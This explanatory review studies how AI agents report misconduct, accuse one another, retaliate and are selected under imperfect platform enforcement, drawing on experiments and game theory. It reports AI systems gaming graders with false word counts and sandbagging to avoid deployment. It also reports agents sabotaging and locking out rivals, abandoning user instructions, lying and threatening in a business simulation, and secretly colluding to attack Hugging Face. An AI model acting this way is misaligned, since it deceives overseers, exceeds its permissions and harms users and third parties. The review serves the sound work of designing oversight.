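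Reporting can also change by accident during training. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles. The model already tended to admit failure, but the training rewarded only correct solutions. Across runs, the solve rate stayed between 34% and 49%, while the share of failures the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Even tiny rounding differences, caused by changes in how the computer grouped its calculations, could have a large effect on admissions. So if a developer adds a penalty for reporting and admissions fall in one training run, the penalty may not be the cause. Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by discouraging the model from drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts.

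None of these experiments penalises an agent for reporting. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) come closer by changing what a model believes about its grader, the process that scores its work. They trained copies of a model on invented documents implying that the grader rewarded either honesty or finishing the task. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

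A late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke a promise 9% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewarded honesty, and 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task. An earlier version was much less sensitive (24% and 40%). The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the main effect was to make it more honest when it expected honesty to be rewarded. The experiment tested whether a model kept a promise, not whether it reported its own mistake, but it shows that a model's beliefs about how others will judge honesty can strongly affect its conduct.

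*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives a condition under which training preserves honest reports. In the paper, models decide whether a program has a bug. A model earns a reward *b* for calling the program correct, and nobody checks that claim. It earns *r* for reporting a bug, but only if a checker accepts its evidence, which happens with probability *p*. To a first approximation, training preserves honest bug reports if *pr* > *b*. For example, if the checker accepts 73.5% of the reports and each accepted report earns 1, *b* must be below 0.735.

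Honesty never collapsed in experimental runs where *pr* was greater than *b*. But when *pr* was three times *b*, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. The models were reporting on someone else's code, so the results apply to self-reporting only by analogy. The results suggest that a reviewer who often rejects honest reports could train agents to stop making them, and that too large a reward could produce false confessions.

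### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a model for admitting misconduct. After the model answers a request, it receives a message asking for a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed each one, and reports any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

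Suppose a model earns 1 for a cheating answer and another 1 if a judge believes what it then says about whether it cheated. If it admits cheating, it earns 2. If it denies cheating and has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, it earns 1.5 on average. But if admitting it meant losing the reward for the answer, confessing would earn only 1, so denying would earn more.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can learn to confess even if OpenAI's judge can be fooled, because the truth is usually easier to tell than a convincing lie. A model might have a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so it learns to cheat. But it can easily show how it cheated. If the judge accepts an honest confession more than half of the time, confessing earns more reward than a lie that works half of the time.

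OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tests designed to provoke misconduct. On average, it both broke instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. The share of its violations that it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. If it did so in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 11% of its violations.

In another test, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both rewards. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to fool the judge by labeling them with false word counts. Its confessions still became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

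Barak and colleagues found that, later in training, the model became more likely to state clearly that its misconduct had broken an instruction. But it seemed to get worse on one evaluation, in which a model might deliberately underperform because a high score would prevent its deployment. In many of these cases, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid the high score. A reviewer would need to know that motive to distinguish deliberate underperformance from an ordinary mistake.

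Another way to train self-reporting, used in *Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026), is to train a model on short conversations in which it answers a factual question, sometimes falsely, and then says whether it told the truth. Questioning the trained models to reveal hidden objectives scored 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for the original model. However, *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* (Chaurasia, Tan and Li) reports that the method also makes a model give more wrong answers to similar questions. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this kind of side effect by putting the honest reporter in a separate component that is switched off while the main model works.

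Confession training may become less effective as models improve. In a reply to *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a reader points out that checking a model's claim that nothing went wrong can be as hard as checking its original answer. A model that can predict which false denials will succeed has less reason to confess.

Confessions can also be false, which matters if a platform uses them as evidence. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports that a control model with no hidden fault, when questioned, described specific, sinister-sounding goals that nobody had trained into it.

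OpenAI's separation of rewards protects a confession only during training. If a platform removes an agent because of its confession, disclosure is risky again, and OpenAI does not report testing whether the model would still confess. A platform also can't let agents keep what they gain from confessed misconduct, as the training method does, because saboteurs would then have little to fear. It could instead protect reports of permitted acts, but this would help the agent with the backup job only if it had records to convince the reviewer that its repair was permitted.

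## When do honest agents accuse or attack first?

An honest agent may report another agent first if it thinks that agent is about to report it, because staying silent wouldn't protect it. Two honest agents can end up accusing each other this way, even though both would rather leave each other alone.

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) describes the same problem with guns. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs armed and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would like to leave and the householder would like to let him, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. The chapter, first published as the RAND paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), is mainly about nuclear war, but Schelling also applies the idea to a gang under pressure from the police. The gang may want to kill members who might inform, so a member who feels threatened has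 a reason to inform first.

Schelling found that such fears often don't reinforce each other. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side. An attacker who catches the other side unprepared gets 0.5, the victim gets −0.5, and both get 0 if they attack together. Each side also has to consider a probability *P* that the other attacks for no good reason, such as by accident. Attacking is then worth 0.5(1 − *P*) and waiting is worth (1 − *P*) − 0.5*P*, so attacking is better only if *P* is above 0.5.

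When both sides know the risks and calculate correctly, fear either makes no difference or makes an attack certain. If *P* is 0.2 for both sides, neither has a reason to attack, and each can work this out about the other, so fear adds nothing to the original risk of 0.2. If *P* is 0.8 for one side, the other side attacks first, and the side with the *P* of 0.8 expects this and attacks too.

### A threshold for accusing first

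A similar calculation works for accusations. Let *V* be the value of everything an agent would lose if a platform removed it, and let *r* be the probability that a false accusation against it succeeds. Accusing first takes time and risks a penalty for a bad report, for a combined loss of *c*. Suppose it also removes the threat, perhaps because the platform ignores reports from an agent under investigation.

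If the agent thinks the other will accuse it with probability *p*, staying quiet costs *prV* on average. Accusing first costs *c*. The agent therefore does better by accusing first if

*p* > *c* / (*rV*)

With *V* = 10, *r* = 0.8 and *c* = 3, the threshold is 3/8, or 37.5%. If better checks cut *r* to 0.2, the threshold is 3/2. No probability is that high, so accusing first is never worthwhile.

| Platform | *r* | *c* | Accusing first pays if the chance of being accused is above |
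|---|---|---|---|
| Weak checks | 0.8 | 3 | 37.5% |
| Weak checks, with a reward of 2 for reporting first | 0.8 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Strong checks | 0.2 | 3 | Never |
| Strong checks, with a reward of 2 for reporting first | 0.2 | 1 | 50% |

Rewards for reporting can undo some of the benefit of good checks. A platform might offer leniency to the first member of a guilty group that informs on the others, which breaks up the group by making each member fear that another will report first. But an innocent agent that expects a false accusation would have the same incentive to report first.

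The formula ignores the possibility that a failed accusation may not stop the other agent. If only a successful accusation removes the threat, and the agent's own report also succeeds with probability *r*, the threshold becomes *c* / (*r*²*V*). With weak checks, the threshold rises from 37.5% to about 47%. The formula also assumes one possible accuser, a single chance to act and an agent that can estimate the probabilities.

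The most important omission for an honest agent is the harm to the agent it accuses. Suppose that agent's standing is also worth 10 and the accuser cares about it as much as its own. An accusation that succeeds 80% of the time then adds an expected harm of 8, and the threshold becomes 11/8, which is above 1. An honest agent with these values would therefore never accuse a colleague it believed to be innocent only to protect itself. It might still accuse a colleague to protect itself if it cared only about its own task, or if it had persuaded itself that the colleague was guilty.

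### How suspicion can spread

Fear can build gradually when it changes how both sides judge evidence. Schelling's example is a radar system that sometimes mistakes a seagull for a bomber. A country that fears an attack will launch its planes on weaker evidence, so it will have more false alarms. Its opponent then has more to fear and lowers its standard of evidence too.

An honest agent that expects a colleague to report it may interpret the colleague's actions less charitably. This is probably the most likely way for an honest agent to accuse first, because it doesn't have to lie. If it trusts the colleague and sees them delete some files, it might ask why. If it expects the colleague to report it, it may see the same deletion as sabotage and file a report it believes.

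Suppose each of two agents' chance of reporting the other is 5%, from mistakes, plus 0.6 times the chance that the other will report it. Both chances settle at 12.5%, because 5% + 0.6 × 12.5% = 12.5%. If the agents react more strongly and the multiplier is 0.9, the chances settle at 50%, even though the original risk of a mistake is still only 5%.

Schelling shows that both sides could be safer if they agreed to make their warning systems less sensitive, but each has a reason to keep its own sensitive. The agreement is also less attractive if someone else might attack. Two honest agents would similarly be safer if they both ignored small oddities in each other's work, but a project that might contain real saboteurs still needs someone to report them.

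Suspicion can also spread through a group whose members have different thresholds. Suppose 100 agents work in pairs and each can report its partner. Twenty are bad and always report. The other 80 are honest, with thresholds spread evenly between 10% and 100%, and each uses the share of agents that have reported so far as its estimate of its own risk of being reported. After the first 20 reports, the honest agents with the lowest thresholds report too, which brings the total to 29. The next totals are 37 and 44, and eventually all 100 agents report.

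Now suppose better checks halve the chance that a false report succeeds. This doubles every threshold, so the lowest is 20%. No honest agent's risk is above its threshold, so the number of reports stays at 20. The checks prevent 80 reports by honest agents, even though the bad agents behave as before.

Making the other side feel safer can also help. Schelling gives the example of two business partners who don't quite trust each other and keep separate padlocks on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, since neither can do business without it. An agent could similarly make sure its colleague has a full copy of the log of their joint work. The colleague could then disprove a false accusation and would have less reason to accuse first.

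### When agents had incompatible tasks

Anthropic has tested what happens when agents get in each other's way without knowing why. In each run, three instances of the same Claude model had four hours to convert a shared copy of a Python program to another language. Each had instructions to use a different one, and none knew at first that the others existed.

With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own. Some stopped other agents' programs or shut those agents out of the system, and some disguised what they were doing.

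Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted the endings into four groups:

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | An agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one of the agents refused to take part any longer |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a resolution, such as standing down |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going on when the run ended |

Mythos 5, which also did best on the hidden-profile task, reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled.

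The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some runs, one agent won by force, then restored the others' access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that its Mythos models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict productively. A more capable agent can make peace more easily but can also attack faster and more effectively.

A truce can also leave some users without what they wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest over which version of the program performed best. The agent using the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but would probably favor Rust. The losing agents then conceded and abandoned their users' instructions. A user might have preferred the agent to stop and ask, as agents did in many of the other truces.

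This conflict came from the agents' tasks, not from a system of punishment. Nobody was judging the agents, and none of them could gain by reporting another. The experiment also differs from Schelling's problem because the program could end up in only one language, so the agents' goals would have clashed even if they had fully trusted each other.

The experiment is still useful evidence about how agents explain obstruction. Each agent was only following its instructions, but the others took its work for hostility. Once the sabotage began, the suspicion became correct, so an agent that looked only at recent events would have had good reason to defend itself. According to Anthropic, the agents that escaped this loop did so by recognising that the others had conflicting instructions. This suggests that a platform could prevent some conflicts by telling each agent what the others have been told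 to do, although Anthropic does not report testing this.

Training agents to defend themselves could make the problem worse. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) reports that Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition, after Anthropic had trained it to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of a later model, Opus 4.8. But Anthropic also left out some training specific to running a business, so it is unclear how much of the aggression came from learning to resist attacks.

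None of this shows that honest agents file reports to protect themselves. The false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations came mostly from bad agents, and the chess players in Le Mercier and colleagues' experiment had been warned of an imposter.

Researchers could test for preemptive accusation by having two honest agents work on the same project, with each agent's standing worth 10 points. They would tell each agent the chance that the other will file a false report, the chance that such a report succeeds, and how many points an agent loses by reporting first. With the values for weak checks, an agent that only maximizes its points should start to accuse when the stated chance of a false report passes 37.5%. In a second version, reporting first would not stop the other agent's report. An agent that accused just as often in this version would not be doing so to protect itself.

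### When the accused can hit back

The threshold assumes that accusing first removes the threat. If the accused agent stays on the platform and can retaliate, an accusation may create a threat where there was none. People in laboratory experiments often retaliate, even when they deserved the punishment.

Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, added a stage to the public goods game. After the usual contributions and fines, each player learned who had fined them and could pay to fine those people back. In groups that stayed together for all ten rounds, players responded to 30% of fines with a fine of their own, and about 85% of these were at least as large as the original.

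Contributions in these groups fell from about 12 of 20 units to about 3.5. In a comparison session where nobody could retaliate, contributions averaged 12.5 in the last round. But that session had only 12 people, who had also contributed more than the other participants when there were no fines.

Retaliation seems to have weakened punishment. Players fined each other less often than in an earlier experiment by Fehr and Gächter that did not allow retaliation, even though there was more selfishness to punish. Only 30% of players gave more after a fine, compared with 89% in the earlier experiment. In six of the ten rounds, groups earned less than they had without any fines.

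*Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) reports that players retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments and that cooperation broke down. Nikiforakis attributes the retaliation partly to strategy and partly to a wish to reciprocate. The players' identifying numbers changed each round, so nobody could build a reputation for retaliating. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* argues that changing the numbers may matter, because players with fixed numbers can follow each other's behaviour over time. AI agents on a platform usually have fixed account names, so an agent might retaliate once to discourage later accusations.

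People also retaliate more when they distrust the punisher's motives. In *Experimental evidence shows that negative motive attribution drives counter-punishment* (Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis, 2020), 96 students played a game in which one person could take money from another. Either the victim or an uninvolved third person could then reduce the taker's earnings. Before learning the punisher's decision, the takers stated how they would respond to every possible punishment. They chose to retaliate in 54.5% of cases when the punisher was the victim and 32.8% when it was the third person.

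The size of the punishment can't explain this difference, because the takers responded to the same list of punishments in both versions. Each person played only once, so the takers also had no future punishment to discourage. In a separate survey of 111 people, 77% considered a victim's punishment at least somewhat biased, even though it left both people with equal earnings.

If AI agents react similarly, a platform could reduce retaliation by having a neutral program make the accusation instead of the agent that was harmed. The agents in Anthropic's experiment did suspect bad motives where there were none. But AI agents showed little sign of retaliation in Teo's public goods games, though they may not have known about the fines. Human retaliation may also depend on feelings that AI agents lack. Kamei (2025) had teams of three discuss their decisions in a similar game and found that they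 retaliated mainly out of emotion. An agent without emotions would still have a strategic reason to retaliate, to deter others from reporting it.

### Retaliation in ratings

Online markets have faced this problem for years, because buyers and sellers can often rate each other. An honest buyer who receives a broken lamp may keep quiet if the seller could respond with a bad rating. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) concludes from feedback on eBay and other platforms that this kind of reciprocity distorts ratings and makes people less willing to trust and trade. In the paper's laboratory experiments, changing how feedback flowed made ratings more accurate and trade more efficient.

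Klein, Lambertz and colleagues found in *Last Minute Feedback*, using a large set of eBay data, that users tended to leave negative ratings at the last minute or not at all. Fear of retaliation would explain both choices, since a last-minute rating leaves the other trader no time to respond. A seller's record may therefore look good mainly because dissatisfied buyers said nothing.

Fear can make an agent accuse earlier or later, depending on the penalty. If an accusation removes its target, a frightened agent does best to accuse early, before the target can accuse it. If the target stays and can retaliate, the agent does best to accuse late or never. A platform that replaces removal with bad ratings might have fewer preemptive accusations but also fewer honest warnings.

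One solution is blind feedback, where the platform publishes neither rating until both sides have rated or the deadline has passed. Suppose a bad rating lowers a buyer's payoff by 10, and a seller who sees an honest complaint retaliates half of the time. Complaining then lowers the buyer's payoff by 5 on average. With blind feedback, the seller rates the buyer without seeing the complaint, so complaining no longer makes a bad rating more likely. The seller might still guess that a complaint is coming and leave a bad rating out of spite, but that wouldn't stop the complaint or reduce its effect.

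Blind feedback works less well if the same two agents meet again, because the accused can retaliate after the next job. A platform can also hide who gave which rating. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) describe eBay's detailed seller ratings, which appear only as averages, so a seller can't identify any one buyer's rating. An average of only a few ratings can still reveal what one buyer gave. If a seller has five ratings of 5 and the average drops to 4.33 after the next sale, the new rating must have been a 1. An AI agent could easily check its average after every job, so a platform would have to add ratings in batches.

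Hiding the accuser's identity also makes it harder for honest agents to defend themselves, because they can't point out that the accuser is a competitor or has made the same false claim before. The platform would have to keep the accuser's identity on record and check for these things itself. It could then protect honest reporters from retaliation without letting liars escape the consequences of a rejected report.

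### When agents protect one another

An agent that fears false accusations can also look for allies. Suppose several agents agree to speak up for any accused member. Their support makes an accusation against a member less likely to succeed, so members have less reason to accuse first. If it cuts *r* from 0.8 to 0.2, it changes the threshold as much as the strong checks did.

A good check makes only false accusations less likely to succeed, whereas loyal allies also weaken true ones. Suppose a platform receives 50 false accusations and 10 true ones each month. As in the earlier example, removing an honest agent does 10 units of harm and leaving a bad one in place does 50.

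| What the allies do | Honest agents removed (of 50) | Bad agents removed (of 10) | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one speaks for the accused | 10 | 8 | 200 |
| Allies defend every member | 2 | 4 | 320 |
| Allies defend members only if the evidence supports them | 3 | 7 | 180 |

In this example, unconditional loyalty saves eight honest agents but also protects four extra bad ones, and it does more harm than good. It would be worthwhile only if each bad agent did less than 20 units of harm. Allies that check the evidence first save almost as many honest agents and protect only one extra bad agent.

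A reviewer should therefore ask whether an ally would have said the same thing if the member had been guilty. An ally that defends every member of its alliance provides no evidence, even when it is right. In the backup example, a colleague that opened the public folder and saw the keys can provide useful evidence for the agent that deleted them.

An alliance can make outsiders more likely to accuse first. If its members support each other's accusations, a false report against an outsider might succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%. With *V* = 10 and *c* = 3, this lowers the outsider's threshold for accusing first from 60% to 37.5%. The outsider could also join an alliance of its own, and the project might then split into groups whose members defend each other regardless of what they have done.

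Agents can also shield each other without an agreement, by not reporting what they see. In 2026, a group of OpenAI agents coordinated in secret during a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Some reasoned that they should continue because the others were doing it. Anderson notes that there is currently no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group.

The agents may have stayed silent for reasons other than loyalty. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the group's hidden message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the agents that knew about the attack may have been the ones least likely to object. OpenAI also believes that training agents to work under the direction of other agents helped make them defer to one another. An agent that habitually defers to others might not report one of them, even if it had nothing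 to gain from protecting that agent.

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so Anderson recommends monitoring a group of agents with models that differ from them, ideally from another model family. The same precaution makes sense when a platform asks agents to vouch for one another. If ten copies of a model all consider a deletion harmless, their agreement may be little better evidence than one copy's opinion.

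## Which agents survive noisy enforcement?

Unlike conforming, concealing and accusing first, selection doesn't require an agent to change its conduct. Some kinds of agent last longer than others, even if they have no memory and don't know the rules.

### Four kinds of agent

Suppose a platform starts with 250 agents of each of four kinds. Helpers are honest agents that sometimes do something unusual and useful, like the agent that switched off the leaking backup job. Cautious agents are just as honest but stick to ordinary work. Appearance managers put their effort into tidy logs and reassuring reports, whatever the quality of their work. Careless violators break rules and don't hide it. Each round, the platform removes some agents, and the rest behave as before. The risks of removal in this example are invented.

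| Kind of agent | Risk of removal per round | Left after 50 rounds | Share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers | 4% | 32 | 8% |
| Cautious agents | 1% | 151 | 39% |
| Appearance managers | 0.5% | 195 | 50% |
| Careless violators | 6% | 11 | 3% |

The number left is 250 × (1 − *r*)⁵⁰, where *r* is the risk per round. The platform has removed 95% of the violators but also 87% of the helpers, and just over half of all the agents it removed were honest. Repairs become much rarer even though no agent has changed.

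After 200 rounds, appearance managers would make up 73% of the survivors and helpers less than 0.1%. Adding new agents doesn't change this much. If the platform replaces the agents it removes with copies of randomly chosen survivors, the shares develop in the same way. If it admits equal numbers of all four kinds every round, each kind's share settles in inverse proportion to its risk of removal, with 7% helpers and 59% appearance managers.

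### When good conduct wins

Changing a single risk can produce a very different population.

| Change | Helpers | Cautious agents | Appearance managers | Violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 39% | 50% | 3% |
| Appearance managers' risk rises to 5% | 15% | 71% | 9% | 5% |
| Helpers' risk falls to 1% | 30% | 30% | 38% | 2% |
| Helpers' risk falls to 0.2% | 39% | 26% | 33% | 2% |

If the platform gets better at catching appearance managers, honest agents make up 86% of the survivors, but most of them are cautious. Helpers are harder to keep. Their 4% risk might consist of the 1% that every honest agent faces and 3% from repairs, since they make a repair in one round out of five and a reviewer mistakes 15% of repairs for sabotage. A perfect reviewer would remove the 3%, leaving helpers with the same 1% risk as cautious agents. Their risk would fall to 0.2% only if making repairs also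 protected them, for example because the platform counted a confirmed repair in an agent's favour when it later judged a doubtful case.

In general, selection favors whatever lowers the risk of removal, and it favors good conduct only to the extent that good conduct lowers that risk. An act's value to other people matters only if it affects which agents the platform removes or which ones someone copies. More copying can offset a higher risk of removal. If operators made 4% more copies of helpers than of appearance managers each round, helpers would gain on appearance managers despite being removed more often.

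In this example, mistakes affect each agent independently. A faulty update to a detector could instead remove every agent that made a repair that day. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population of copies that all face the same circumstances. In its example, the environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations and following a rule of conduct in the other 20%, and a copy that chooses wrongly leaves no successors. If every copy always finishes the task, the whole population dies out in the first generation that rewards following the rule. Long-run growth is fastest if 80% of the copies finish the task and 20% follow the rule, even though each copy then succeeds 68% of the time instead of 80%. If each successful copy leaves three successors, this population grows by about 82% per generation on average, compared with 50% for one that splits evenly.

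Shared mistakes can therefore preserve variety that independent mistakes would eliminate. The exact split assumes that a wrong choice is always fatal, and few platforms come close to that. Brennan and colleagues also warn that a badly designed environment can shape agents towards bad conduct as effectively as a good one shapes them towards good conduct.

### Selection among language-model agents

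*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that produced selection without adaptation. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered the same arithmetic question each round for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts (standing instructions). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined an agent 500 for each wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged an agent 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) it wrote.

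When an agent went bankrupt, it was replaced by a new one whose prompt was a reworded copy of one from the five most profitable survivors. Nobody told the agents about the payments, and they had no feedback or memory, so they could not have adapted. In a neutral version, the researchers removed and copied agents at random.

| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
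|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market that fined mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Market that charged for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral version | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The changes in the neutral version were not statistically significant, but they suggest that rewording a prompt may by itself make answers longer and more accurate. The drop to 10% happened despite any such effect.

Accuracy fell in the second market, although no rule favoured wrong answers. The model is much more accurate when it writes out its working, but prompts that discouraged writing saved money and so spread. One of the surviving prompts included the line "Silence is mandatory". In eight of this market's ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single founding prompt.

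Useful repairs could disappear in the same way. A prompt that tells an agent to look into anything odd makes it more likely both to discover leaking keys and to open files that trigger a flag. A platform that removes agents over those flags will lose such prompts, even if it never meant to discourage repairs. However, Pilgrim and colleagues did not test mistaken sanctions, and they used only one model and one simple task.

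### What operators and platforms copy

A ban removes an account but not the model and prompt behind it. If the operator opens a new account with the same model and prompt, the mix of agents stays the same. If the operator instead copies the prompt of a competitor still in good standing, that prompt spreads. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models this kind of imitation with 512 users, who each choose a language model and an attitude for their assistant and tend to copy users whose assistants do better. Users occasionally switch at random, so the population never settles completely on one combination, but it stays close to the one that imitation favours.

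Developers also select agents when they decide which models to retire and which records to train on. In the four-group example, helpers fall from 25% of the agents at the start to 8% of those that survive 50 rounds. The survivors' logs would therefore contain few examples of useful repairs, and a new model trained on them might rarely attempt one, even though it had never been at risk of a sanction.

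Unlike natural selection, this process involves people who can see what they are choosing. An operator that reads its agents' work may keep a helper despite a ban. The danger is greatest where operators run too many agents to check and judge them only by whether they are still active.

Agents that revise their own instructions can become deceptive. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competed for contracts in a simulated bidding arena and refined their strategies by reflecting on earlier rounds. Deception consistently emerged across 50 scenarios and six models. Because the individual agents changed, an operator could prevent this by not letting them rewrite their strategies. That would not stop the selection in Pilgrim and colleagues' market, where the agents never rewrote their own strategies.

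### The hot stove effect

Agents can also learn to avoid a useful act because of bad luck. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. An agent that gives up an act after an unlucky result collects no more evidence about it, so it never finds out that the result was unlucky. If its first results are unusually good, it keeps trying the act and soon learns that they were better than usual.

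For example, 1,000 agents can make repairs, and each repair has a 10% chance of a mistaken sanction, such as a short suspension. Repairs are worth making as long as this risk is below 25%. The agents don't know the risk, so each one stops once more than 25% of its own repairs have led to a sanction.

| Repair | Agents that attempt it | Agents that are sanctioned and stop | Risk according to their own records |
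|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 100 | 100% |
| Second | 900 | 90 | 50% |
| Third | 810 | 81 | 33% |

After three repairs, 271 agents have stopped making them, even though repairs are worth making. These agents remember correctly what happened to them, but they overestimate the risk. They will keep overestimating it because they make no more repairs that could correct the estimate.

The effect does not require an agent to give up completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) describes a learner that tries something twice, then ten more times if the average result was good, or once more if it was bad. The true average is zero and the results have a standard deviation of 1. The average of all the learner's results is −0.14 in expectation, and about 59% of learners end with a negative average. The bias is negative because ten more results dilute a lucky start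 much more than one more result dilutes an unlucky start.

Reasoning correctly only partly solves the problem. Denrell shows that when learners weigh the evidence by Bayes' rule, their beliefs are right on average, but most of them can still end up too pessimistic. Researchers have used this effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. If you stop dealing with someone after one bad experience, you miss the good ones you would have had later.

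Denrell and March argue that competitive selection, like learning, is biased against new and risky options. Agents that learn more slowly or remember less reliably are more willing to try such options again, but they also stay longer with bad ones. An agent that forgets a suspension after five rounds will resume whatever it was suspended for, whether that was useful repairs punished by mistake or actual sabotage.

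### Bad luck in written lessons

Many agents learn by writing themselves notes, and *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether bad luck affects those notes. Each of 256 invented tasks offered an agent a choice between a tool that had worked 80% to 93% of the time and one that had worked 50% to 70%. A scripted run used the better tool, which failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson and chose a tool for the next run. That session could also see the full record of both tools, which covered at least 180 runs each.

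Across 11 models, models in the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson, and 0.4% of the time after reading an irrelevant note. The rate after reading the lesson varied widely by model. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The effect was about 4 percentage points in tasks where the record included a statement that failures were independent, compared with 18 in tasks without it, where a model could reasonably suspect that the tool had just broken.

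Two changes to the instructions for writing lessons lowered the rate. Asking the model to judge whether the decision had been sound, given what was known beforehand, lowered it to 7.5%, and a neutral instruction that allowed the model to write that nothing needed to change lowered it to 3.1%. An operator could use similar wording when an agent makes notes about a sanction, so that one mistaken ban doesn't lead the agent to adopt a permanent rule against repairs.

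The experiment shows only the first half of a hot stove effect. Each model made a single choice, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would keep avoiding the better tool. The failures were also technical errors, not sanctions. But some models abandoned the better tool even though they had the evidence, and an agent relying only on its own few experiences would probably do worse.

Agents that choose other agents can make the same mistake. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model delegated 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two peers. One peer was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. The models tested, including GPT-4 and GPT-5, usually committed to one peer within the first few rounds, and it was often the worse one. After three questions each, the worse peer is ahead about 25% of the time by luck, so a few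 early results are a poor basis for a permanent choice.

An honest agent with an unlucky start may therefore get no chance to improve its record. In Choi and colleagues' larger experiments, telling agents to balance trying new peers against using the best one often worked less well than choosing peers at random. An algorithm that gives extra weight to peers with little track record worked better. *Failing to Explore* (2026) similarly found that language models explore too little in three other interactive tasks, though simple measures such as running several attempts in parallel improved their results.

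### How accurate the signals must be

Enforcement can also favour honest agents. Ye and Steinhardt report that their best mechanism, which judged reporters by their whole record, removed half as large a share of good agents as Naive did when both removed the same share of bad agents.

Even a poor reviewer can become reliable if it judges an agent many times. For example, a reviewer might mistakenly find fault with 20% of an honest agent's work, and find fault with 40% of an appearance manager's work. The platform removes an agent if the reviewer finds fault with at least 30% of the work it reviews from that agent.

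| Reviews per agent | Honest agents removed | Appearance managers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 83% |
| 30 | 13% | 91% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% |

In Yang and colleagues' simulations, an allowance for ordinary complaints protected honest merchants' sales in a similar way. But repetition helps only if the reviewer faults the helpers' work less often than the appearance managers'. If helpers' repairs look so suspicious that the reviewer faults 40% of their work and only 20% of the appearance managers', 100 reviews will remove 99% of the helpers and 1% of the appearance managers. Repetition also helps less if the errors are not independent, for example because the reviewer misunderstands the same kind of repair every time.

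We can work out how accurate an audit would need to be in the four-group example. The platform audits a share *a* of all rounds by examining the work itself instead of the log, and removes any agent that fails. An appearance manager fails an audit with probability *d*, and an honest agent fails by mistake with probability *e*. Helpers start with a risk 3.5 percentage points higher than appearance managers, so they last longer only if, roughly,

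*a*(*d* − *e*) > 0.035

If the platform audits 5% of rounds, the audit works only if appearance managers fail it at least 70 percentage points more often than honest agents. At 10% of rounds, a gap of 35 points is enough, so a fairly crude audit can work if it is frequent. Helpers would still be at a disadvantage to cautious agents, because the reviewer would still mistake repairs for sabotage. Penalties for standing out would add to that disadvantage, since repeatedly removing whatever exceeds an anomaly threshold can steadily narrow what agents do.

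A platform may not notice that its signals are too weak. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated models that hold many "beliefs", each with a score on a safety test and a true value to the world. Models with better scores left more descendants. When scores and true values were unrelated, the share of beliefs that scored well but did harm rose from about 25% to 35%. When scores and true values matched perfectly, the share ended at zero. Average test scores ended nearly the same in both cases, so the scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

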